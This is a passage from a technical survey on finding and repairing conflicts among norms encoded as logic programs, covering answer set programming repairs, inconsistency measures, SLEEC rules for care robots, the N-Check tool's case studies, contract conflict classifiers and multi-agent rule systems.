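The program explains each problem by quoting the statements involved in their original English and listing the facts that made them apply. For the captain who did not authorise the mission, it lists the conditions that failed: this officer is not a colonel and did not authorise anything. Such gaps matter because an agent that prefers explicitly permitted actions may never choose one that the author forgot to mention.

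The framework also ranks problems between duties and permissions. The most urgent is a duty to do something forbidden, then a duty not to do something permitted, then a duty to do something the policy neither permits nor forbids.

Gelfond and Lobo handled the colonel's case by assuming statements 1 and 2 were defeasible and giving statement 2 priority. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to a programmer, who may know less about the subject than the policy's author. The objection is fair, since the programmer could set the wrong priority without the author ever finding out.

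Each of Inclezan's checks covers one action in one given state, so someone has to think of a problem case, such as the colonel's, before it can be checked. A choice rule like the one in Kim's program could turn the check into a search for such cases. Inclezan's framework also excludes rules whose conditions mention permissions or duties, so a duty cannot depend directly on another duty. Inclezan left the building of a usable system to future work. One of the printed rules would not run, because its conclusion contains a variable that appears in none of its conditions.

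Some conflicts between policies arise only after a certain sequence of events. Santos and colleagues describe work by Li and others, who translated the rules of institutions into ASP and generated every possible sequence of events. The program reports a conflict when one institution treats a fact as true while another treats it as false.

### Why one successful run proves little

Testing a rule base on examples, as programmers normally test software, is a poor way to find situational conflicts. With 40 facts that can each be true or false, there are more than a trillion possible inputs, and the tests may not include one that causes a conflict.

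Even for a single input, a consistent answer set does not show that the rules are free of conflict. Suppose either of two courts can hear Kim's case. Criminal courts publish the names of offenders, and the law forbids publishing a minor's name:

```
hears(youth_court) :- not hears(criminal_court).
hears(criminal_court) :- not hears(youth_court).
minor(kim).

publish(kim) :- hears(criminal_court).
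-publish(kim) :- minor(kim).
```

The program has two candidate answer sets, one for each court. In the one with the criminal court, the program derives both that the court publishes Kim's name and that it does not, so the solver discards it. The other is consistent, and the solver returns it without warning. The conflict between the last two rules is latent because it is present in a discarded candidate, while another answer set keeps the program consistent.

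This latent conflict does harm by determining which court hears the case, although nobody wrote a rule that sends minors to the youth court. It can also cause trouble later. If the youth court closes and a clerk deletes the first rule, the program will have no answer set, and the clerk will probably suspect the deletion instead of the two rules about publication. To find the conflict earlier, a programmer can rename `-publish` to `neg_publish`, ask for all answer sets, and look for any that contains both `publish` and `neg_publish`.

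Most debugging tools for ASP start from a failure that has already happened. *Resolving Constraint-Induced Inconsistencies in ASP Using lambda-Extensions* (Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner, 2025) describes several, including DWASP, which asks the user what should be true until it has isolated the faulty rules. This helps with a known failure, but it needs an input that causes one. *Sorting Strategies for Interactive Conflict Resolution in ASP* (2023) states that all the conflicts in a program must be resolved to guarantee that no consistent input causes a failure.

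### Adding conditions until no input causes a contradiction

Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner (2022) give a method for meeting this requirement. They separate the input facts from the rules, which stay the same from case to case. The input must be consistent and may mention only statements that no rule concludes. A user can enter that Kim is a minor, for example, but not that the court punishes Kim.

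Two rules conflict if they pass three tests:

1. Their conclusions are opposites, such as `punish` and `-punish`.
2. Neither rule has a condition "not B" where the other has the condition B.
3. Their conditions, leaving aside those with "not", do not include both a statement and its explicit negation.

Kim's two statutes pass all three. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner prove that if no pair of rules passes all three, the program cannot derive a contradiction from any allowed input. This is because allowed input cannot contradict itself or a rule's conclusion, so any contradiction must come from two rules with opposite conclusions.

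The test checks each pair of rules separately, so it sometimes raises false alarms. If one rule applies to adults and another to minors, the test reports a conflict, because nothing in the two rules prevents someone from being both. Writing `-minor` instead of `adult` removes the false alarm.

#### Computing the repairs

To remove a conflict, the method adds conditions to one of the rules, which Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner call a λ-extension (lambda-extension). Suppose the law also forbids courts to punish people who are insane:

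```
punish :- killed.
-punish :- minor.
-punish :- insane.
```

The homicide rule conflicts with both of the others. The method collects their conditions and looks for a minimal set that includes at least one condition from each rule. Here that set has to be "minor" and "insane". It then adds the negation of each to the homicide rule:

```
punish :- killed, not minor, not insane.
```

The rules can no longer contradict one another, whatever the input. The method also offers versions with explicit negation, so there are four possible repairs. With `not minor`, the court punishes a killer whose age nobody has recorded, and with `-minor` it does not.

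Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner therefore want an expert to choose among the repairs. In their medical example, a rule recommends a therapy for patients with an advanced form of a disease, and three other rules exclude some of these patients. The method finds five minimal repairs. The shortest adds only two conditions, but it also excludes some patients with a low laboratory value who could have had the therapy under the original rules. The expert picks a repair that requires earlier treatment with drug N, because doctors use that drug only when standard treatments have failed, a fact that is not in the program. The example is invented, and the paper proves properties of the method without testing it with doctors.

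An easier way to prevent contradictions is to make every rule give way whenever its opposite holds. Wright used this approach for Kim's two statutes, where both rulings were defensible. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner show how badly it can work elsewhere:

```
-allergic :- not reaction.
allergic :- positive_test.
may_eat_peanuts :- -allergic.
```

People count as not allergic if they have no known allergic reaction, and as allergic if they test positive. Someone with a positive test and no known reaction makes the program contradictory. If every rule gives way to its opposite, there are two answer sets, and in one of them this person may eat peanuts. A λ-extension instead changes the rule about reactions:

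```
-allergic :- not reaction, not positive_test.
```

The repaired program now has one answer set, which doesn't permit peanuts. But the program still permits them for anyone who has never had a test or eaten a peanut. The method guarantees only that the rules don't contradict each other, so dangerous rules can remain.

#### When the method gets stuck

The method cannot always find a suitable condition to add to a rule. Suppose the general rule is that birds fly, and a second rule is that birds that are penguins do not. The method cannot narrow the penguin rule, because that rule already includes the general rule's only condition, being a bird. It has to narrow the general rule instead, which is what most people would want. If two conflicting rules have the same conditions, someone has to introduce a new distinction.

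The order of repairs can also matter. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner give an example in which a rule has to be repaired in two stages, and one choice in the first stage makes the second impossible. They suggest splitting up the conflicts differently or changing the other rules.

The method handles contradictions and some integrity constraints, but not odd loops such as the three courts that each defer to the next. For the constraint `:- obligatory(A), forbidden(A)`, it treats each rule that makes an action obligatory as conflicting with each rule that forbids the same action, if both rules' conditions can hold at the same time.

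The 2025 paper extends the approach to longer constraints. In its example, one set of rules prescribes chemotherapy for leukaemia, another prescribes immunotherapy for melanoma, and a constraint forbids giving both. The program works until a rare patient appears to have both cancers, at which point it has no answer set. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner add conditions to the treatment rules in advance so that the rules never prescribe both. They leave constraints that contain "not" for future work.

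### How hard are the checks?

How much computation a check needs depends mainly on whether it compares two rules or reasons about the whole program. The table gives the worst case for each, and the ASP entries assume programs with no variables and no "or" in the heads of rules.

| Check | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Matching two norms by unification | linear in their size |
| Testing two rules for a conflict | a quick comparison of their conditions |
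| Does the program have an answer set for a given input? | NP-complete |
| Is there an input for which it has none? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is an ontology in the language OWL-DL consistent? | NEXPTIME-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but the number of candidates may double with each extra statement. Finding an input that leaves the program without an answer set is harder, because after guessing the input, the computer has to show that no candidate is an answer set. NEXPTIME-complete problems are even harder, because even a machine that always guessed correctly could need exponential time. Santos and colleagues report that OWL-POLAR's method for anticipating conflicts always finishes in principle but is impractical in the worst case.

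These are worst cases, and solvers often do far better on actual programs. Pairwise tests are still attractive because a computer can easily compare every pair of rules in a large program, while there are far too many possible inputs to try one at a time.

### Three norms that conflict only together

Suppose a hospital gives a care robot three norms:

- Be at the bedside or at the door.
- Do not be at the bedside.
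- Do not be at the door.

The robot can obey any two of the three norms. It can obey the first and second by standing at the door, the first and third by standing at the bedside, and the second and third by waiting in the corridor. It cannot obey all three at once, so a program that compares norms only in pairs will miss the conflict.

Santos and colleagues state that all the detection methods in their survey, which cites no work after 2015, find only conflicts between two norms. Researchers have since applied satisfiability checking, which can test more than two rules together, to SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms).

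Checking every group of three is not a general solution. A program with 500 rules has more than 20 million such groups, and adding the corridor to the robot's choices, with a ban on waiting there, produces a conflict that needs four norms. It is better to give the solver all the norms at once:

```
{ at(bedside); at(door) }.
:- not at(bedside), not at(door).
:- at(bedside).
:- at(door).
```

This program has no answer set, which reveals the conflict. To find the cause, the programmer can remove one norm at a time. Removing any one of the three norms makes this program consistent, so the conflict requires all three.

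Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner proved that pairwise checking is enough for rules that each conclude a single statement, where contradictions always involve two opposite conclusions. The example doesn't contradict their proof, because the robot's first norm requires one of two things. Expressing that norm takes an "or" in the conclusion or a constraint with "not", and their method allows neither.

### Measuring how inconsistent a rule base is

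A check on a large rule base may find hundreds of conflicts, and somebody has to decide which to deal with first. Inconsistency measures assign a number to a rule base, with zero for a consistent one. *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures* (Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such measures to norms. Most of them rely on minimal conflicts, which are sets of norms that conflict but stop conflicting if any one norm is removed. The robot's three norms form one minimal conflict, and so do Kim's two statutes.

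| Measure | Kim's two statutes | The robot's three norms |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a conflict? (1 means yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Number of minimal conflicts | 1 | 1 |
| Number of norms involved | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of 1 ÷ size over all minimal conflicts | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Number of maximal consistent subsets, minus one | 1 | 2 |
| Fewest norms to drop | 1 | 1 |

(The fifth measure also adds one for each norm that causes a conflict by itself, but there are none here.)

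The value of 1/3 comes from a single minimal conflict with three members. By this measure, the robot's norms are less inconsistent than Kim's statutes because the conflict is spread over more norms. The measures based on norms involved and on maximal consistent subsets give the opposite ranking, and the other three give a tie. So a score is of little use unless its author says which measure produced it and why that measure suits the purpose.

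Some measures also take a lot of computation. *Some Complexity Results on Inconsistency Measurement* proves, under standard assumptions, that counting minimal conflicts in propositional logic is harder than counting the models of a formula, which is already hard.

#### Programs that become consistent when they grow

ASP needs its own measures because a new fact can remove a contradiction. Suppose a clinic's program has two rules that apply unless a doctor is present. One concludes that a nurse may give a drug, and the other concludes that the nurse may not. Adding the fact that a doctor is present removes the contradiction because neither rule then applies. In classical logic, new information can never remove a contradiction.

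Ulbricht, Thimm and Brewka (2016), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Answer Set Programs*, therefore count the fewest rules one must add or delete to make a program consistent. They also define a measure that counts the contradictory statements in each answer set and takes the lowest count. The two measures can rank programs in opposite orders. If the clinic's program has the same fault for three different drugs, the answer set contains three contradictions, but the single fact about the doctor removes them all, so the scores are three contradictions and one change. In another of their examples, three separate pairs of rules each produce a contradiction about the same statement, so the scores are one contradiction and three changes.

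The number of changes is more useful to someone planning repairs. But it weights all changes equally, so deleting the true fact that Kim is a minor counts as much as amending a statute.

#### Using the scores to make decisions

Arieli and colleagues mainly use their measures to draw conclusions from conflicting norms. A statement follows if requiring its opposite would make the rule base more inconsistent. Suppose Kim used a knife, and another statute requires courts to punish knife attacks. Two norms now favour punishment and one forbids it. Dropping one norm is enough to restore consistency. If we also require the court to spare Kim, we have to drop two norms, so it follows that the court should punish Kim.

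This in effect decides by counting norms, so when a legislature covers the same wrong in several statutes, each statute counts separately. Arieli and colleagues warn that some combinations of measures and inference rules lead to counterintuitive conclusions, and that users must choose combinations carefully.

Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner propose counting how many other rules depend on a rule's conclusion, so that an expert can see how far a repair might spread and look first at the repairs that disturb the fewest rules. They also mention that software could apply any repair scoring below a chosen threshold without asking anyone, though they warn against choosing repairs merely because they are technically easy. For the therapy rule, such software would choose a repair by this count, which doesn't reflect the expert's reason for preferring drug N.

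## How well do the checks work on rules written by ethicists and lawyers?

Most of the checking methods described so far have a weak test record, because their designers tried them on examples they had made up. SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) are a better test. Ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers write them together for particular robots and other systems. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give this rule for a robot that helps patients get dressed:

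```
when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes
    unless curtainsOpen
```

Capitalized names stand for events, and the others for measures, which are facts the robot can check at any moment. The "unless" part can also state what the robot should do instead. Here it doesn't, so open curtains only cancel the ten-minute deadline, and the robot can still dress the patient in front of an open window without breaking any rule. To protect the patient's privacy, the rule writer has to add `then not DressingStarted`.

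*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how people arrive at such rules. They start from a principle, such as respect for autonomy, and choose something the robot can detect as a stand-in for it, such as whether a person agrees to a call for help. Then they write rules about the stand-in.

### From English to a logic program

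*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) translates SLEEC rules into logic, ASP and Prolog. In its example, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, the robot should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

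The translation depends on what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues conclude that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" only suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome, because the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they read "p unless q" as "if not q, then p". In "p unless q, in which case r", the last clause adds "if q, then r".

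With longer names than in the original, the curtain rule becomes:

```
must_open(Y) :- asks(X, Y), dressed(X).
must_open(Y) :- asks(X, Y), not dressed(X), distressed(X).
must_not_open(Y) :- asks(X, Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
must_explain(X, Y) :- asks(X, Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
```

This is the ASP version, and the Prolog one is essentially the same. If an undressed, distressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, both systems derive that it must.

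The versions in classical logic and ASP differ when information is missing. Suppose a user asks the robot to open the curtains, and the robot can't tell whether they are dressed or distressed. In classical logic, the rules imply neither a duty to open the curtains nor a duty to keep them closed. In ASP, `not dressed(X)` and `not distressed(X)` both succeed, so the robot must keep the curtains closed. This protects the user's privacy, but the curtains also stay closed if the user is distressed and the robot has failed to notice.

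Troquard and colleagues write that their translation makes it effortless to verify that a set of rules is consistent. This is true of logical consistency, but `must_open` and `must_not_open` are separate predicates, like `obligatory` and `forbidden` in the case of Kim, the minor who killed someone, so deriving both is not a logical contradiction. Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, share a room and both ask for the curtains to be open. Ana is dressed, while Ben is undressed and calm. The program derives that the robot must open the curtains and that it must not, and the solver reports no problem unless someone adds a constraint against having both duties. If only Ana asks, the program derives only the duty to open the curtains, and the constraint cannot protect Ben because the rule applies only to the person who asks.

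### Questions for a solver

N-Check, Feng and colleagues' method, turns questions about a set of SLEEC rules into satisfiability problems. A satisfiability checker takes a list of requirements and either finds a way to meet them all or proves that there is none. Here, a solution is a trace, a timed record of events and measures.

| Problem with the rules | What the checker has to satisfy | The problem exists if |
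|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict: triggering a rule always leads to a breach | All the rules, with this rule triggered | no trace exists |
| Redundancy: a rule adds nothing | All the other rules, with this rule broken | no trace exists |
| Over-restriction: the rules prevent something desirable | All the rules, with the desirable behaviour | no trace exists |
| Insufficiency: the rules allow something undesirable | All the rules, with the undesirable behaviour | a trace exists |

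For example, suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so if it ought to be able to stay for at least half an hour, the rules are too restrictive. People using N-Check have to write down the desirable and undesirable behaviours themselves, so it can only find gaps they have thought to ask about.

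Situational conflicts are harder to detect. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, a home-care robot must call emergency support within two minutes if a smoke alarm sounds. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but it must not call during that time if the user doesn't agree. These rules can conflict if the alarm sounds while the user is on the floor and doesn't agree to a call.

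Suppose the user falls and refuses help. If the smoke alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot has to call by the third minute, so it can't obey both rules. If the alarm sounds in the third minute, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

To find such a conflict, the checker needs a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. This condition doesn't translate directly into a search for a single trace, so Feng and colleagues use the fact that every deadline in the language covers an unbroken stretch of time. An action is blocked if the whole period in which it must happen lies inside periods in which it must not. The checker looks for a history in which someone triggers a rule whose response is blocked. Feng and colleagues prove that any conflict found this way is real, but acknowledge that the method misses situational conflicts in which no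 response is blocked.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the smoke alarm conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. This makes the rules consistent because the robot always has time to call after the ban ends. But if the alarm sounds just after the fall, the robot still has to wait for the minute to pass before it reports a fire. A person has to notice that an exception for fires would be better.

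#### What the proof reveals

When no trace exists, the checker produces a proof, and N-Check uses it to explain the problem. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 10 minutes of any request, and another requires it to do so within 20 minutes if the user is dressed. To test whether the second rule is redundant, N-Check looks for a trace that obeys the first and breaks the second:

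1. To break the second rule, there must be a request from a dressed user, with no opening in the next 20 minutes.
2. By the first rule, the curtains open within 10 minutes of that request.
3. These two statements contradict each other, so no such trace exists and the second rule is redundant.

The proof uses the request, the opening and the two deadlines, but not the fact that the user is dressed. N-Check therefore highlights only the parts of the rules that the proof needed, which excludes the condition about clothing. For a situational conflict, it first shows the history that leads to the conflict and then highlights the clauses responsible.

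### Nine case studies

Feng and colleagues evaluated N-Check on rules for nine systems, including a home-care robot already in use, a drone that treats tree diseases, a hospital triage system, and software that monitors whether drivers are paying attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system, and reviewed them by hand before anyone ran the tool. They then met the tool's developers to go through the results and decide which reports were real problems.

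| Problem | Confirmed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The confirmed problems add up to 68, although the abstract gives 62 and the table of repairs covers 63. Each system took less than a minute to check on a laptop.

The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence for the tool, because the people who wrote the rules had reviewed them without catching these conflicts. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its case study, so it was easy to overlook. The absence of vacuous conflicts is consistent with this, since a rule that nobody can ever follow is much easier to spot by eye than one that fails on a rare combination of facts. Eight of the situational conflicts were in the rules for monitoring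 drivers, and three of the nine systems had none.

More than half of the confirmed problems were gaps, which no test for contradictions would find. The gaps also led to the most discussion. For example, the authors had to decide whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. The six false alarms came from descriptions of undesirable behaviour that were too general.

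In the same sessions, the authors fixed the problems they could, but one problem in the driver-monitoring rules was too complex to fix in the session. Of their changes to the rules, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. Twenty of the 52 new rules were for one system, a car that makes way for emergency vehicles. The rules need to be checked again after so many additions.

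The people who wrote the rules told the developers that they would rather have used the tool from the start, which they thought would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. They also wanted it to suggest repairs. All of them were co-authors of the paper, so they were not neutral judges, though they had no part in developing the tool. The study had no control group working without it.

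### Making the diagnosis readable

A correct diagnosis is of little use to a lawyer who can't understand it. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, a 2025 paper on an earlier checker called SLEECVAL, reports that people without technical training find the checker's counterexamples hard to interpret. The tool it presents uses a language model to help explain them.

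In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) improved the software behind N-Check. They first gathered complaints from eight people with the same mix of professions as in the 2024 evaluation, except that a doctor replaced one engineer. This study also reports 233 rules, but only 40 problems. The participants lost time to typing errors and undefined events because the software didn't point them out. The diagnoses also listed every measure at every moment, though only a few were relevant to the problem.

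The new version checks the text as people type and shows only the relevant measures. When the rules fail to prevent something undesirable, it also lists the rules that mention the events involved. Kolyakov and colleagues tested it on four people, each of whom resolved one conflict and one gap with each version. The paper gives these times without a unit, but they are presumably minutes:

| Participant | Conflict, old version | Conflict, new version | Gap, old version | Gap, new version |
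|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 | 6.46 | 2.45 |
| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 | 3.30 | 1.29 |
| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 | 4.26 | 3.10 |

Everyone was faster with the new version. It is hard to say how much the better diagnoses contributed, because each person worked on different systems with the two versions, and the new one also completes words automatically. The times also don't show whether the repairs were good. The list of related rules helped when it was short, but a list of nine was hardly better than reading the whole rule base.

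### Conflicts that were not in the encoding

Feng and colleagues could count false alarms because the people who wrote the rules judged every report. The researchers couldn't count missed conflicts, since nobody knew how many conflicts the 233 rules contained. A later study of one of the nine systems gives some idea of what an encoding can leave out.

The system is a network of sensors worn by a patient. In 2024, N-Check found no conflicts among the system's 29 rules. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, modelled the system's ordinary tasks as well as its norms and translated both into SLEEC rules automatically. When they ran N-Check again, it reported a conflict. Once outdoor tracking starts, the system has five minutes to carry it out, but if the patient restricts their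 consent to partial tracking during that time, another rule forbids the system to continue. This conflict is between a norm and a routine task, so a check on norms alone was unlikely to find it.

Two experts in software requirements and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data, change how the system transmits it, and remove the rule that banned outdoor tracking after a change of consent. This resolved the conflict, but largely by dropping the rule that enforced the patient's decision. The checker's result therefore doesn't show that the revised policy protects the patient's autonomy. No patient, ethicist or lawyer took part, although Silva Junior and colleagues say that resolving such a conflict requires non-technical people too.

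### Conflicts planted in contracts

Researchers can measure missed conflicts if they put the conflicts there themselves. Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, did this with business contracts, which averaged about 6,100 words. Their software copied a randomly chosen norm, and a volunteer edited the copy so that it conflicted with the original. Together with an older collection, this gave 228 conflicting pairs and 11,329 pairs without a conflict. The conflicts are of four types:

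| Type | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb | 97 | The specifications may be amended; they shall not be amended |
| Different modal verb and wording | 61 | The seller must direct inquiries to the buyer; the seller may not redirect them |
| Different action or details | 30 | Deliver a prototype by 1 May; deliver it by 12 June |
| Conflicting condition | 40 | Meet all legal standards; meet them only if previously agreed |

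The method works on the English text, so nobody has to translate the contract into logic. A program turns each norm in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, joins the two lists, and passes them to a standard classifier. On pairs that do conflict, the classifier identified the type of conflict correctly 77% of the time. When the test also included pairs without a conflict, which made up half of it, accuracy fell to 70%. Aires and colleagues note that most of the correct answers were then for the pairs without a conflict. An earlier neural network that only detected whether two norms conflict reached 84%.

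These figures would look worse on a real contract, where nearly all pairs of norms are harmless. A contract with 100 norms has 4,950 pairs. If a detector wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, a lawyer has to sort through almost 800 false alarms to find perhaps one or two real conflicts. None of the conflicts N-Check reported were false alarms, but only because people had already written the rules in a formal language.

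The planted conflicts also differ from accidental ones. Most were made by copying a norm and editing it, so the two norms often look alike, and Aires and colleagues found that the earlier network tended to flag pairs that start with the same characters. Real conflicts may be between clauses that are pages apart and share hardly any words. Nobody checked the volunteers' work either. The two delivery dates in the table are compatible by the joint-compliance test, because a supplier who delivers by 1 May meets both deadlines.

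Synthetic data is common in this field. Italiani and colleagues list a larger collection of 6,230 conflicts in contracts and policies as synthetic. Their own benchmark, Clash-of-Leges, takes its conflicts from real case law on legislation. Real conflicts, including the contradictory Italian rulings that XAI-LAW reports, are a harder and more realistic test than synthetic ones.

### Comparing compliance checkers

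Compliance checkers determine whether someone's conduct obeys a set of norms. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* draws on a published comparison of the main checkers that handle conflicting norms. Only a few could directly read RDF, a standard format for linked data on the web. The others need the data converted first, which takes too long for very large datasets. The checkers also lack a common way of describing norms, so their results are hard to compare.

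The comparison covered six systems, including an ASP solver and PROLEG, and used a licence agreement with eight norms. One norm forbids the licensee to publish an evaluation of the product without approval, and another requires publication if the evaluation was commissioned. The agreement has no rule for which prevails, so the researchers decided that the duty to publish does. They also specified in advance, for each system, which norms override which others. The comparison shows how to encode and apply priorities in different systems, but doesn't test whether any of them would have detected the conflicts.

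## What happens when agents keep separate rules and nobody checks them together?

Every check described so far needs all the rules in one place, but in many systems the rules are kept separately. A hospital may run a dozen programs from different suppliers, and a company may have to follow laws that several governments wrote independently. The rules of a group of agents are globally consistent if they contain no contradiction when taken together, and checking each agent separately can't establish this.

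### Two authorities and one door

Suppose a hospital robot controls the door of an isolation room and takes orders from two offices, each with its own rule base:

```
% fire safety office
obligatory(open(D)) :- alarm, door(D).

% infection control office
forbidden(open(D)) :- isolation_door(D).
```

The fire office's rules contain no prohibitions and the infection office's rules contain no obligations, so neither office will find a conflict by testing its own rules, even in every possible situation. Adding the rule `conflict(A) :- obligatory(A), forbidden(A)` to one of the two files doesn't help. The conflict appears only when someone loads both files together, or when the alarm goes off and the robot breaks a norm whatever it does.

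The sheriff of Middlesex was in the same position, but the evidence about software comes mainly from models. In *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, Li considers conflicts very likely when people design institutions (sets of norms that govern software agents) independently and for different goals. In *Contextualized Institutions in Virtual Organizations*, Li, Jiang and colleagues find the same problem inside a single organisation, where each institution regulates one aspect of the work but the same agents have to obey them all.

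Normative pluralism means that several systems of norms apply to the same people. Li, Balke and colleagues (2013) write in *Legal conflict detection in interacting legal systems* that this is now normal for companies, and sometimes for individuals who don't realise it. Their example is Facebook Ireland, which they also used in a poster in Palmirani and Sartor's *Proceedings of the First JURIX Doctoral Consortium and Poster Sessions* (2013). European Union law allowed the company to export personal data only if the data would be adequately protected, while American law required American companies to cooperate with surveillance.

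The program, written in ASP, keeps the two laws separate and connects them through bridge rules. When Facebook shares a user's data without consent, one bridge rule records a data export under EU law and another records a data collection under American law. The program then compares the results and reports a strong conflict if one law requires an act that the other does not permit, and a weak conflict if one law permits an act that the other does not.

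The program can detect a conflict here only because the modellers entered as a fact that the US National Security Agency guaranteed no acceptable protection. If the protection counts as adequate, EU law permits the export and the conflict disappears. The Irish regulator had ruled that Facebook was not breaking EU law, although in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbour decision behind that ruling. A detector of this kind can show that two laws conflict on a given reading of the facts, but it can't determine whose reading is authoritative.

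### One contract, two verdicts

Separate legal systems can also decide the same case differently without ordering anyone to do incompatible things. (This is the situation Hill calls competition.) Li, Balke and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems*, modelled a contract between a British software company and an Italian customer. The story has five events:

1. The customer agrees to pay 1,000 euros by a deadline, or else a penalty of 10,000 euros.
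2. The customer pays only 500.
3. The British company demands the penalty.
4. The damage turns out to be 5,000 euros.
5. A judge reduces the penalty to 5,000.

Under article 1384 of the Italian Civil Code, a judge may reduce a penalty if it is clearly excessive or if the customer has performed part of the contract. Li and colleagues found no counterpart in British law. Their program runs the same sequence of events through a model of each legal system. The British model doesn't include the last two events, so the program substitutes an empty event for each to keep the two histories aligned. It then compares the histories step by step and reports any fact that holds in only one. At the end, the customer owes 10,000 euros under British law and 5,000 under Italian law.

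A test for joint compliance would miss this, because a customer who pays 10,000 euros has satisfied both systems, though the customer would presumably want to know in advance. Neither company can change the law, but they can specify in the contract which country's courts will handle claims.

The case models real legal provisions, but its figures are invented and it isn't based on an actual lawsuit. Both models must use the same name for the same thing, because the program can't match "penalty" in one with "damages" in the other. Li and colleagues assume that somebody has already aligned the vocabularies. The program also checks only the sequences of events it receives. It can generate every possible sequence, but Li and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation. Their Italian model has six kinds of outside event, so even if we ignore the amounts and the parties, there are 7,776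 sequences of five events and more than 60 million sequences of ten.

### Two agents that never settle

In the examples so far, each authority could at least reach its own conclusion. Agents that consult one another can fail to reach any. Suppose a hospital's front desk allows a visit unless the ward forbids it, and the ward, which doesn't trust the desk, forbids any visit the desk has allowed:

```
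% front desk
allowed(visit) :- not ward:forbidden(visit).

% ward
forbidden(visit) :- desk:allowed(visit).
```

The word before the colon names the agent whose conclusion the rule consults. There are four possible combinations, and none of them lasts:

| Does the desk allow the visit? | Does the ward forbid it? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | Nothing stops the desk, so it allows the visit |
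| yes | no | The ward sees this and forbids the visit |
| yes | yes | The desk sees the ban and withdraws its permission |
| no | yes | The ward has nothing left to forbid and lifts the ban |

After the last row, the agents return to the first. If each acts on the latest message, they repeat the cycle forever, and the visitor gets a new answer every few seconds. If each waits for the other's final decision, they deadlock because neither decides. Each program works by itself, since the desk has exactly one answer set for any fixed answer from the ward, and the ward has exactly one for any fixed answer from the desk. Together, the programs amount to the self-defeating rule that something holds if it does not hold, with half of the rule on each machine.

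*Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems* (Brewka and Eiter, 2007) provides the standard theory. A multi-context system consists of several contexts, which here are the agents. Each context has a knowledge base, a logic for drawing conclusions from it, and bridge rules, which add statements to the knowledge base depending on what other contexts do or don't believe. The logics can differ, so one agent can run ASP while another uses classical logic. An equilibrium assigns each context a set of beliefs that its logic accepts, given its knowledge base and the statements its bridge rules add under that same assignment. This extends the idea of an answer set from one program to a group.

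A system without an equilibrium is inconsistent, and *Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) notes that an equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. Agents can therefore get into an inconsistent state, but this doesn't show how often working systems do.

A failure in one agent need not stop the others. *Symmetry Breaking for Distributed Multi-Context Systems* (2011) describes partial equilibria, which cover only the agent that receives a query and the agents it consults, directly or through others. A kitchen robot that uses no information about visits can therefore keep planning meals, but the car park's agent cannot give a stable answer if it reserves a space for every allowed visitor.

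#### Four ways to repair it

Researchers explain such failures with what they call diagnoses. A diagnosis names some bridge rules to switch off and others to apply unconditionally, so that the system has an equilibrium again. The visit example has four minimal ones:

| Repair | Resulting equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Switch off the desk's rule | Nobody allows or forbids the visit |
| Switch off the ward's rule | The desk allows the visit |
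| Make the ward's ban unconditional | The ward forbids the visit and the desk does not allow it |
| Make the desk's permission unconditional | The desk allows the visit and the ward forbids it |

The last repair counts because each agent's beliefs are now stable, even though the visitor has a valid pass and is banned from the ward. In an equilibrium, the agents have stopped changing their beliefs, but they may still disagree. Excluding this outcome requires a constraint that covers both agents together.

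In *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (2011), a diagnosis has two parts because a bridge rule can be at fault either by applying when it shouldn't or by failing to apply when it should. The search for faults covers only the exchange of information and leaves each agent's own knowledge base unchanged. This is sensible if the agents belong to different owners, but less suitable for the isolation room, where the problem is what the two offices want.

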